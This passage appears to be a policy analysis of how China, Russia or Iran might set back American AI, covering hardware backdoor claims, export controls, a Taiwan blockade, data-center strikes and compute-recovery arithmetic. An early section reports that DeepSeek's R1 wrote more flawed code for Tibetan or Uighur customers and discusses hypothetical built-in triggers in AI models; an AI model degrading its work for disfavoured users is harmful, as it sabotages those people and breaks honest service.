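The best-known warning concerns DeepSeek. Lohn cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that code from DeepSeek's model had more security flaws when the request mentioned a Tibetan or Uighur customer. In CrowdStrike's tests of the R1 model, published in November 2025, 19 percent of the programs it wrote in ordinary use contained severe security flaws. The figure rose to 27 percent when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

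CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have caused this, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned it. Chinese rules require AI models to follow the Communist Party's line, and a model that learns to treat certain groups as undesirable might also write worse code for them. If so, state policy affected the code without anyone intending to sabotage it. A deliberate backdoor in a Chinese model is still hypothetical.

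The effect is also modest for most American users, who have no reason to mention Tibet. For those who do, the number of programs with severe flaws rises from about 19 in every 100 to about 27. A company that reviews its AI-written code carefully should catch many of these flaws, whether or not the sensitive subject caused them. Models from other countries also produce code with serious flaws. In a survey by the security company Aikido, 20 percent of organizations reported serious vulnerabilities from AI-generated code, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

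To detect a pattern like this, testers have to give the model the same task many times, changing only the supposed customer, and compare the results. They also have to guess which customers or subjects to try. A company that learns of a problem can switch to another model quickly, but it may still have thousands of pieces of old code to check.

Russian models can have political behavior built in as well. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent describes a test of six models on seven facts about the war in Ukraine. Alice, an assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its Russian answers and refused to answer 86 percent of the questions in English. Each figure may represent just six of seven questions. Few Americans use Alice, so Russia has much less opportunity than China to do harm in this way.

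Beijing seems to have the same worry about American models. Lohn argues that the Communist Party's need to control information makes it very aware that designers can build a worldview, or perhaps a trigger, into an AI system. He sees that fear in the requirements China places on its own developers.

A hidden flaw would also be an awkward means of retaliation. Once an American company has downloaded a model, the Chinese developer can't change that copy, so the flaw would have to be there before the dispute began. The developer could put one in a later version, but companies might be wary of installing a new Chinese model during a crisis.

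## Could suppliers in China disable or starve American data centers?

China has repeatedly and openly restricted exports of materials in response to American technology policy. No one has publicly confirmed that China has hidden a means of sabotage in equipment it sold to the United States. A hidden switch could stop a machine in seconds, while an export ban on a metal may take months to hurt a factory that has some in stock.

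### The transformer at Sandia

Harris and Harris write in their Gladstone AI report that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers". A back door is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. They link to a story by CBN, a Christian broadcaster. Faithwire's *The Weak Link* (2021) appears to be a version of the same story. It relies on Joe Weiss, a control systems engineer, who said China could take over a transformer and everything it supplies.

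Weiss had claimed in a May 2020 blog post that an American utility tested a newly delivered Chinese transformer and found electronics that did not belong there. SANS ICS's *Defense Use Case 7* (2020), a paper from a security training organization, found that he cited no sources and did not explain how he had learned this. The paper gave the claim a credibility score of zero, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*.

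In summer 2019 the government diverted a second Chinese transformer to Sandia National Laboratories for testing. A federal power agency had bought it for a site in Colorado. The manufacturer, Jiangsu Huapeng, said it had delivered more than 7,000 large transformers worldwide without a cybersecurity incident (Behr and Vasquez, 2020, *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*). American companies had made most of the digital controls on the transformer sent to Sandia.

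The Energy Department would not discuss what Sandia found. In 2021 Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council, said the laboratory had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off. Mabee, in *Chinese Transformer Threat Now Confirmed*, treats his statement as proof. Saddler may well have seen secret reports, so his word counts for more than Weiss's, but he was also running for the Senate at the time, and nobody has published a test result to support him. The back door is therefore only suspected. It can't have caused damage at the Colorado substation, because the transformer never arrived there.

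Harris and Harris also write that most substations contain Chinese components that could serve as back doors. Chinese origin alone doesn't show that a component could be used this way. A transformer is mainly steel, copper and oil, and a hacker could use only its monitors and digital controls.

### Radios in inverters

Inverters convert the current from solar panels and batteries into the kind the grid uses. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and cellular radios in some Chinese batteries. Its two sources would not give their names, the manufacturers' names or the number of devices, according to the reprint in The Watch, a US military magazine. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert with no obvious reason to protect Chinese manufacturers, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications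 Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025).

The Energy Department then inspected about 30 Chinese-made inverters. Nichola Groom of Reuters, who saw the report, wrote in February 2026 that officials had found no definitive evidence of deliberately added malicious radios. Two inverters didn't match their documents, which the department judged unintentional. This is the best public evidence on the question, and it considerably weakens the original story. But 30 is a small sample, and the published findings don't cover the batteries.

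A manufacturer may not need a hidden radio, because inverters normally have a remote connection for updates and maintenance. In November 2024 someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, though Reuters could not find out how many. The incident led to a dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and Sol-Ark, an American supplier. There is no public sign that a government ordered the shutdown or that it caused a blackout, but it is the closest thing on record to a Chinese supplier switching off American power equipment. According to DW, there is no known case in Europe of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a grid.

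The Energy Department warned that any device able to communicate carries some risk of remote access, though it added that one compromised inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* (Chi, 2026), therefore goes too far when he says the department's investigation "cleared Chinese equipment of suspicion".

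### The disputed server boards

In the most famous claim about hidden hardware, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese military agents had planted tiny chips on server boards made for Super Micro, a California company, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 unnamed people. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cybersecurity agency said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Super Micro tested a sample of boards and found nothing malicious.

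Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021 that cited some former officials by name. But nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. Even *Distrust Grows*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns against dependence on Chinese imports, calls such reports unconfirmed. Bloomberg described the chips as tools for espionage and did not claim that anyone had used them to break a server.

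Beijing has made a similar accusation against Nvidia. In 2025 it questioned the company about supposed tracking and remote shutdown functions in chips sold to China, and Nvidia denied having any. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, was skeptical of that accusation too, as quoted in the discussion under Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

Inspection can't fully settle these disputes. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from the mine to its installation, which no country could do for a whole data center. China's potential losses may be a better guide to how it would behave. Huawei alone shipped 29 percent of the world's inverters in 2022. If a Chinese supplier were caught sabotaging equipment on its government's orders, buyers in many countries would stop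 trusting Chinese products, and engineers would know what to look for. China would have little reason to risk those losses in peacetime, but it might in a war that had already closed those markets.

### Washington's own ban

The American government may interrupt the supply of Chinese power equipment before China does. On August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment for the high-voltage grid. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026) lets the energy secretary block purchases from suppliers controlled by certain foreign governments. Trump cited the growth of AI and data centers, and wrote that such equipment "might have digital backdoors". The White House did not answer when Greig asked what had prompted the order (*White House bans foreign-made equipment for power generation over cyber backdoor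 concerns*, 2026).

The detailed rules are due by December 24. *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the communications regulator had already put foreign-made inverters on its list of security threats in July. When news of that plan came out, the Chinese embassy objected to the "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters* (Ma, 2026).

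The August order would affect data centers more than utilities, which have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since Trump's first grid order in 2020. Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm, estimates that the supply of power transformers will fall 15 percent short of demand this year. American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* in Tom's Hardware. China also supplies over 40 percent of imported batteries and nearly 30 percent of some kinds of transformers and switchgear.

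Harris and Harris predicted in April 2025 that China would quietly divert such equipment to its own data centers, and that Americans would blame the delays on high demand. This would be an attractive way to apply pressure because it is hard to prove. But Chinese manufacturers seem to have been shipping more transformers to the United States at the time, and they would lose a booming market by stopping.

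### Chinese export controls since 2023

China's restrictions on materials are much better documented than any back door. The commerce ministry publishes them, so it is clear who imposed them. The ministry usually justifies them on national security grounds, but their timing strongly suggests retaliation.

| What China did | What came just before | Status after the 2025 truce |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: required export licenses for gallium and germanium | US chip controls in October 2022, then Dutch limits on chipmaking machines, days earlier | Left in place |
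| October 2023: extended licensing of graphite | Tighter US chip controls, three days earlier | Left in place |
| December 2024: banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | US controls on memory for AI chips and on about 140 more companies, one day earlier | Suspended, now until January 27, 2027 |
| February 2025: required licenses for tungsten, indium and three other metals | A 10 percent US tariff, the same day | Left in place |
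| April 2025: required licenses for seven rare earths | Much larger US tariffs, two days earlier | Left in place |
| October 2025: added five rare earths and some foreign-made products | A US rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries, ten days earlier | Suspended, now until January 10, 2027 |

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. The October 2025 controls came closest to targeting AI directly. China said it would decide case by case whether its rare earths could go to makers of advanced chips or to developers of AI with military uses, including companies outside China that used Chinese material. Most of these rules had not taken effect when Trump and Xi met in South Korea that month and agreed to a truce. China then suspended the October controls and the 2024 ban for a year.

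In November 2026, Beijing extended both suspensions, but only by two months. On November 9 the ministry announced that the October controls would stay suspended until January 10 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). This was part of a wider extension of the truce that both governments formalized that day (Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). On November 24 the ministry also extended the suspension of the 2024 ban, which had been due to end three days later (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

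Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, called the November 24 decision a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the decision roughly matched the timing of the trade truce. Such short extensions also let China keep threatening to restore the ban while the two governments negotiate.

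China never suspended the part of its 2024 notice that bans exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run computers for the Pentagon, so China could try to apply that ban to them without writing a new rule. The April 2025 licensing also still applies to dysprosium and terbium, which Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes as critical for high-performance magnets.

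This pressure seems to have worked. In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare earth magnets. If Lutnick was right, China used the magnets as leverage to get more AI chips, which fits the view that it would rather catch up with American AI than disable it.

### What a cutoff would do

The processor in an AI server is mostly silicon, so a shortage of these materials would affect the parts around it first. Gallium is used in the lasers that send data between nearby servers and in some efficient power converters. Optical fiber contains germanium, and the amplifiers on long fiber routes use erbium, one of the five rare earths covered by the suspended controls. Antimony is used in flame retardants in circuit boards and in some backup batteries. Yttrium coatings protect the inside of the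 machines that etch silicon, and those machines also contain rare earth magnets.

Engineers can replace some of these materials. Silicon power converters do the same job as gallium ones but waste a little more energy, and copper cables can replace lasers over very short distances. Yttrium coatings are harder to replace, because a chipmaker has to test any new coating for months before trusting it with expensive wafers.

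The United States uses roughly 20 tonnes of gallium a year, about one truckload, which is small enough to stockpile. Yet when China announced its first controls in July 2023, the Pentagon had a reserve of germanium but none of gallium. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a stockpile of critical minerals with about $12 billion in funding. Starting new production takes longer than stockpiling. Aluminum refineries outside China could extract gallium as a by-product, but most would need new equipment and a buyer willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

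Prices outside China have risen sharply. Germanium went from just above $1,000 a kilogram at the start of 2023 to almost $5,000 in September 2025, according to data from the price agency Fastmarkets cited in the Financial Times. Yttrium oxide rose from about $6 to $270 in Europe during 2025, Reuters reported, while the price inside China barely moved.

For a data center, the price of germanium or gallium matters much less than whether the metals are available. Suppose a server contained ten grams of germanium, a generous estimate. A rise from $1,000 to $5,000 a kilogram would add $40 to a machine that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But if the supplier of one of its lasers couldn't get any gallium, the server might sit unfinished.

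Middlemen make a complete cutoff unlikely. After China's 2024 ban, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped to 3,834 tonnes in about five months, more than in nearly all of the previous three years combined. Reuters traced part of the trade to a Chinese-owned company. It was harder to get rare earth magnets past the controls, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it had run short of them. No American data center is publicly known to have shut down for lack of a Chinese material.

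The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a full Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of its output. It predicted that germanium prices would rise only 26 percent, so its model was clearly incomplete, and the real cost could be higher. China's direct loss would be much smaller. At $500 a kilogram, all the gallium America uses in a year is worth $10 million.

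China's indirect losses are larger. Its exports of rare earth magnets in May 2025 were 74 percent lower than a year earlier, which hurt its own manufacturers. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane to China until the two countries reached a deal. Customers also look for other suppliers after a scare. Japan got about 90 percent of its rare earths from China when China interrupted shipments in 2010, and has since cut that share to around 60 percent. Each use therefore weakens China's best economic weapon a little, and China probably gets more from threatening a ban than from keeping one in force for years.

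### A blockade of Taiwan

A blockade of Taiwan would do far more harm to American AI than any of these bans, because it could stop most production of the chips themselves. TSMC's Arizona plants would keep running, but they make a small share of its advanced chips, and in 2025 those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Samsung and Intel could take some orders, but a chip designed for TSMC's factories would have to be redesigned for theirs, which can take more than a year.

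Finished chips are light and leave Taiwan by air, while almost all of the island's fuel arrives by sea. A naval blockade might therefore hurt chip factories first by reducing their electricity supply. CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade and estimated in 2025 that Taiwan's natural gas would last about ten days and its coal about seven weeks. Taiwan's government could give chip factories priority, but would then have to cut power to homes or other industries.

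Most published estimates cover the whole economy:

- Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that losing Taiwan's contract chip production for a year would cost electronics makers nearly $500 billion in revenue.
- A 2023 paper from the US International Trade Commission found that a major disruption could raise the American price of logic chips, the kind that do the computing, by up to 59 percent.
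- Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a blockade would cut world output by 5 percent in the first year. The United States would lose 3.3 percent and China 8.9 percent.

All three came out before most of the current AI construction boom, so they probably understate what AI companies would lose. As a rough estimate, if the stock of AI chips had been doubling every ten months and deliveries stopped completely, American companies would have about two-thirds of their planned compute after six months and 43 percent after a year. They would keep the chips they already had, so they would still be ahead of China, but China would go on making its own chips in the meantime.

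China's AI industry would lose less from a blockade of Taiwan than it once would have, because TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in November 2024, under American pressure. But the rest of the Chinese economy still buys huge numbers of Taiwanese chips, and the 8.9 percent loss of GDP that Bloomberg estimates would be a severe depression for a country whose leaders rely on growth for much of their support. China would not accept that loss just to answer a chip ban. If it did blockade Taiwan, it would almost certainly do so over Taiwan itself. The damage to American AI would be a side effect, though Chinese planners would surely notice it.

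### Russia's smaller hand

Russia had its best chance to disrupt chipmaking in 2022 but had little effect. Many chipmaking machines use neon in the lasers that print circuits. Two Ukrainian companies had been making about half of the world's chip-grade neon, much of it from gas collected at Russian steelworks, and both stopped when Russia invaded. That May, after Western countries had cut off Russia's chip supplies, Moscow began requiring government permission to export neon and similar gases. Its trade ministry put Russia's share of the world supply at 30 percent.

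Neon prices soared, but there was no known major shutdown of chip production. Factories had gas in storage, learned to recycle it and found other suppliers. The South Korean chipmaker SK hynix, for example, replaced about 40 percent of its neon with domestic gas within months. Other buyers turned to China, which gave Beijing some of the influence Moscow had lost.

Russia also mines about 40 percent of the world's palladium, which manufacturers use to plate connectors and chip packages. Russia could ban exports, but chipmakers need only a little palladium and could outbid carmakers, who use most of the supply in exhaust systems. A ban would also cost Russia money it needs for the war.

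In November 2024, six months after the United States passed a law to phase out Russian uranium, Russia restricted exports of enriched uranium to America. It had been supplying about a quarter of the enriched uranium used in American reactors. AI companies have signed contracts for nuclear power, so a long shortage could eventually raise their costs. But reactors are refueled only every 18 to 24 months, and utilities buy fuel well ahead, which gives them time to find another supplier.

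## How far would attacks on data centers set AI back?

Even one enormous attack on American data centers would probably set AI back by months, not years, as long as chip factories kept working. The only real test of anything similar came in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Six months later Amazon still had not brought all of them back, but its cloud business had grown anyway.

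### Iran's strikes on Amazon

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and killed its leader, Ali Khamenei. The next day, one of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates caught fire. Amazon at first said only that "objects" had hit it, and about 60 Amazon services in the region were down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Another site in the Emirates and one in Bahrain later failed. Amazon confirmed that drones were the cause nearly 36 hours after it first reported trouble, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Drones hit the two sites in the Emirates directly, and one struck close enough to the Bahrain site to damage it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

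The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and firefighting caused water damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute article.

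Amazon's customers lost computing, storage and databases. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) lists as affected three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, an app that millions of people use for taxis and food, and describes the disruption as both regional and global. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) calls it localized and limited compared with earlier Amazon failures caused by software. Chan was writing on the third day, but his description still seems better, because every affected company Christian names does its main business in the Gulf. Neither mentions any harm to an American AI model.

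Repairs to Amazon's Gulf data centers went badly. Amazon reported progress on March 3, but Iran hit the data centers several times during the war, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Some customer workloads continued to run normally, but at the end of April Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026).

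In mid-September, Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its three groups of data centers in the Emirates, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers' data is permanently lost. Most customers had already moved to Amazon sites elsewhere, using backups or copies of data they could still reach. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment but has given no date for reopening.

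Harris and Harris were told that a disabled data center would take "six months at least" to repair, and the repairs in the Gulf make that guess look reasonable. But the war probably lengthened those repairs, because a company has little reason to rush new servers into a building that might soon be hit again.

The loss was small for Amazon as a whole. The Emirates and Bahrain are two of its 39 cloud regions. In the second quarter of 2026, just after the strikes, its cloud unit took in $42.2 billion, a record pace. The company plans to spend $220 billion this year, mostly on infrastructure.

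### Why the backups failed together

Each Amazon cloud region has at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers that can take over from each other. The zones are within 100 kilometers of each other because data has to pass between them almost instantly. They are far enough apart for the region to survive a fire or a local power failure, but not an attack by a country whose drones can reach all of them.

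Amazon lost two of its three zones in the Emirates. Suppose that a region has three equal zones, each running two-thirds full. If one fails, the other two can take on all its work, and customers may not notice. If two fail, the last one has room for only half of the region's work.

Engineers accept this risk because accidents rarely happen in two zones at once. If each zone had a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day, and the failures were unrelated, two particular zones would both fail that day only one time in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because someone who has decided to hit one zone may well decide to hit the next.

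The remedy is to keep a copy much farther away, which Amazon leaves to its customers. Some Gulf banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally do this, Christian explains, because local rules required them to keep their data inside the country, so they had to wait. An American AI developer can keep a second copy of its weights a thousand miles away in many places within the United States.

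### What carries over to the United States

American data centers are not much tougher than those in the Gulf. Chan points out that Amazon's fences, guards and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. Experts interviewed for Axios's *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* thought American sites could be vulnerable to physical strikes. They also thought the Pentagon and other security agencies had little spare capacity to replace what they lost, particularly during a war.

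An AI company could find it harder to move its work elsewhere than a Gulf bank did. A bank's software runs on ordinary servers, which Amazon has in many countries. A developer that lost a large training cluster would need tens of thousands of AI chips in one place, and other companies would already be using most of the suitable clusters. The developer would still have saved copies of its model but might have nowhere to load them.

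The biggest difference is distance, since Iran's drones only had to cross the Gulf. According to the Modern War Institute article, most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own countries, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. China and Russia have missiles that can reach the American mainland, but Washington would see them coming and could not be sure they weren't carrying nuclear warheads.

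Iran also had much less to lose by hitting an American company, because American aircraft were already bombing it. If China or Russia attacked one in peacetime, it would be starting a war with a nuclear power. The comparison with Iran would be closer during a war over Taiwan or in Europe, especially for American-owned data centers abroad. The Modern War Institute article suggests that Russia might use gray-zone attacks against data centers in northern Europe. China would be unlikely to attack Malaysia, where American companies are building heavily, but it might press the Malaysian government to deny those companies access to their own sites.

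An attack could also set AI back by deterring investment. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. Constellation benefits when data centers are built in America instead, so he had a reason to exaggerate the risk in the Gulf. Investors have not fully abandoned the region, and Saudi Arabia and Oman are still planning very large sites. But if an attack inside the United States made insurers unwilling to cover data centers there, the loss of new construction might set AI back more than the physical damage.

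### Russian sabotage in Europe

Russia can do physical damage far from its borders without firing anything from its own territory. CSIS counted 12 Russian attacks in Europe in 2023 and 34 in 2024, though the evidence of Russian involvement is stronger in some cases than in others.

One of the clearest cases of sabotage linked to Russia is a fire in March 2024 at a London warehouse that held satellite internet equipment for Ukraine. The fire caused about £1 million in damage. A British court sentenced the organizer to 17 years in prison. Prosecutors said he had worked for the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, and had recruited other young British men to help.

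That July, parcels caught fire at freight sites in Germany, Poland and Britain. Western security officials told The Wall Street Journal that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had been testing a way to start fires on cargo planes bound for North America. Russia denied it. If the officials were right, this is the closest the sabotage campaign is publicly known to have come to the United States.

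The German parcel had caught fire in Leipzig, and in August 2026 someone tried to attack the city's Leipzig/Halle airport, a major freight hub. A drone carrying explosives closed the airport for more than two hours, according to *Sprengstoff-Drohne am Leipziger Flughafen* (Schwedhelm, 2026). Later that month, local media reported that investigators had found a third drone and more suspected explosives (Euronews, *Third drone and suspected explosives found at German airport*, 2026).

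On September 1 the German government blamed Russia for the drone attack at Leipzig airport and announced new measures to punish Moscow, according to taz's *Drohnen auf Leipziger Flughafen* (2026). The country's top police official called the incident a "hybrid attack" and part of a long campaign to destabilize Europe, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport*. Investigators have leads on two suspects, but so far only media reports link one of them to the GRU, a Russian intelligence agency (Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026)). The Kremlin routinely denies such sabotage.

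Some attacks that look Russian were probably carried out by someone else. In January 2026 an arson attack cut power to about 45,000 Berlin households, and a left-wing extremist group claimed responsibility.

The campaign makes it plausible that Russia could damage a data center in Europe, and perhaps one in America, while denying any involvement. Such attacks seem much less likely to slow American AI. Russia's recruits have often been amateurs, and the Leipzig attack, apparently more ambitious than most, closed an airport for an afternoon. To destroy even a tenth of American compute this way, Russia would need many successes at about the same time, because the police and the companies would be on guard after the first few. China is not publicly known to have run a comparable campaign of arson and bombing in the West.

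### How quickly compute would recover

AI compute is growing so fast that most of the chips America will have in two years do not exist yet, and nobody can destroy them today. Suppose American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and an attack destroys 90 percent of it in one day. Chip factories keep running, and companies go on putting new chips into new buildings as planned. If the stock before the attack was 1, then the stock *t* years later is

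2.5^*t* − 0.9.

The first term, 2.5^*t*, is the stock the country would have had without the attack, and the 0.9 is what it lost. The stock returns to its pre-attack level of 1 when 2.5^*t* reaches 1.9, which takes 0.7 years, or about eight months. This doesn't require rebuilding any of the destroyed data centers, because the new chips were already going elsewhere.

The country would still be behind schedule at that point, since it had planned to have 1.9. Its delay is the time between when it reaches a given amount of compute and when it would have reached that amount without the attack. Three years after the attack, it would have 14.7 instead of 15.6, which is a delay of less than a month.

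How far an attack would set AI back depends heavily on how fast computing capacity is growing. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The table also includes growth of only 1.5-fold a year, in case the boom ends or the attack frightens investors.

| | 2.5-fold growth | 3.3-fold growth | 1.5-fold growth |
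|---|---|---|---|
| Months to regain the old level | 8.4 | 6.5 | 19 |
| Months behind schedule the next day | 30 | 23 | 68 |
| After one year | 5.8 | 3.2 | 27 |
| After two years | 2.0 | 0.9 | 15 |
| After three years | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9.2 |

At the current rate of growth, losing nine-tenths of its compute would put the United States about three months behind where it would otherwise have been after one year, and about a week behind after three years. If an attack destroyed 1 percent of American compute, the equivalent of a very large data center, national growth would replace it in three or four days. The company that owned the site could lose months, but its competitors would continue their work.

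Fast growth in compute is less helpful to people who want to restrain AI by agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that as compute grows, a country has less time to respond after it catches a rival breaking a deal.

Stopping chip production would make the delay much longer. If no new AI chips arrived for a year after the same attack, and production then resumed at the rate where it stopped and grew as before, a country with 2.5-fold annual growth would need 20 months to regain its old level instead of eight. After three years it would be 14 months behind schedule instead of less than one month, and it could never be less than 12 months behind, because the whole schedule would have moved by a year. Faster growth would barely help, since at 3.3-fold a year the country would still be about 13 months behind after three years.

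Destroying the chip factories would set AI back three to five years. It would almost certainly mean a war over Taiwan, which would do far more harm to the wider world than to AI.

This arithmetic overstates the damage by treating the lost chips as if they would have lasted forever, when companies would have retired many of them within a few years anyway. But it also assumes that companies left with a tenth of their computers, and presumably not much more than a tenth of their revenue, would keep buying chips as if the attacks had never happened. They would be unlikely to manage that without government money.

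It also measures the number of chips, which is not the same as progress in AI. With 2.5-fold growth, the country would have only 45 percent of its planned computing time in the first year and 83 percent over three years. Researchers could not run all their planned experiments, and some discoveries would still be delayed after the number of chips had recovered.

### A model of delays to superintelligence

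A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much losing chips would delay AI progress. It uses a forecast of global compute growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters to estimate how much compute each country will have. It also includes a model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because developers need fewer chips to get the same result as algorithms improve, it measures "effective compute", which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the software. It sets the amount of effective compute needed for superintelligence, then calculates how much later a country would reach that amount if it lost some of its chips.

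In the model, destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute once causes very little delay. Damaging chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the damage comes early, because cutting off the supply has less effect once a country has installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both compute and chip production doesn't make the peak delay much longer, but the attack stays effective until later. The delay is greatest when the attacker also keeps destroying 90 percent of all new compute every month, which amounts to fighting an indefinite war.

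In the model, large attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If an attack comes less than a year before superintelligence would have arrived, the delay is at most three years. A government that wanted to attack would therefore have to choose between acting early, before it had good evidence that superintelligence was possible, and waiting for that evidence, when an attack would achieve much less.

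The victim could also recover part of the loss by giving the surviving chips to its best AI project. In the model, the government gives 90% of the remaining compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of the combined attack on data centers and chip production.

Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading AI company owns 20. In the model, customers use 37 percent of the company's compute, which leaves 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroys 90 of the country's 100 units and the government gives the company nine of the remaining ten for research, the company has about 70 percent as much research compute as before. An attack that destroyed only half the country's compute could speed up the leading project it was meant to slow, because the same 90 percent share would give the company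 45 units for research, more than three times what it had before.

That result depends on the government acting within a month and on the chips being easy to combine. But the chips would be spread across many buildings owned by different companies, and fast links between distant sites take time to build. The chips could still run experiments and small jobs separately. Every other business that relied on them would also lose its service, and a government at war might need some of those businesses more than it needed a better model.

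The model's weakest assumption is probably that construction continues on schedule. Its author admits that investors and insurers would be alarmed, and says the results apply to a country that is determined to keep racing and pays whatever that costs. The assumption about software is also doubtful. In the model, AI speeds up AI research so much that better algorithms soon make up for the missing chips. Mazarr, who expects superintelligence to come slowly and unevenly, would presumably disagree. If software improves more slowly, losing chips would cause a longer delay than the model predicts.

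Other simplifications favor the attacker. The model takes the share of compute destroyed as given, without assessing whether a real military could destroy that much. It also leaves out hacking and attacks on anything other than compute and its production, so its results have little bearing on the covert sabotage that is expected to come first under MAIM.

### Why a Chinese first strike looks almost infeasible

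The model's author thinks an American strike of this kind on China would be very difficult and a Chinese one on the United States almost infeasible. By a conservative count, either attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites. China would have to destroy many more than the United States would, with armed forces much less able to operate across an ocean.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If so, China would have to destroy about 86 percent of US compute to eliminate the US lead. The United States would then pull ahead again, since it has also been adding chips about seven times as fast as China.

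Attacking the chip supply would also cut off the American chips that Chinese companies still import or smuggle. If the United States retaliated by destroying a similar share of Chinese compute, China would be further behind than before. Russia has much less AI to lose, but it would have to hit as many targets and run the same risk of nuclear war.

This reasoning applies to an attack intended to stop American AI for years. A government that only wanted to punish the United States could attack a single site and would not care how soon the country's computing capacity recovered. The Iranian strikes were attacks of this kind. They did nothing to stop American companies from developing AI, but they hurt Amazon, frightened its customers and made other companies wonder whether they were next.

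A Chinese government that wanted to delay US AI development would also have to consider how the United States would use the delay. After a strike on its data centers, the United States would probably move its most advanced AI work to protected sites under military control and treat China as an enemy. The strike might delay superintelligence by a year or two and then leave it under the control of a country China had just attacked.

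## What deters an attack and what could provoke one

Neither China nor Russia is publicly known to have carried out a destructive attack in response to an American AI policy. But governments have launched such attacks over other grievances, and those cases give some idea of which American acts would be most likely to provoke one.

### Possible provocations

The United States tightened its chip controls again on November 16, 2026. It now requires licenses to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that the chips will end up in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week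 later, the ministry extended its suspension of the 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States, so it seems to have valued the trade truce more than retaliating quickly.

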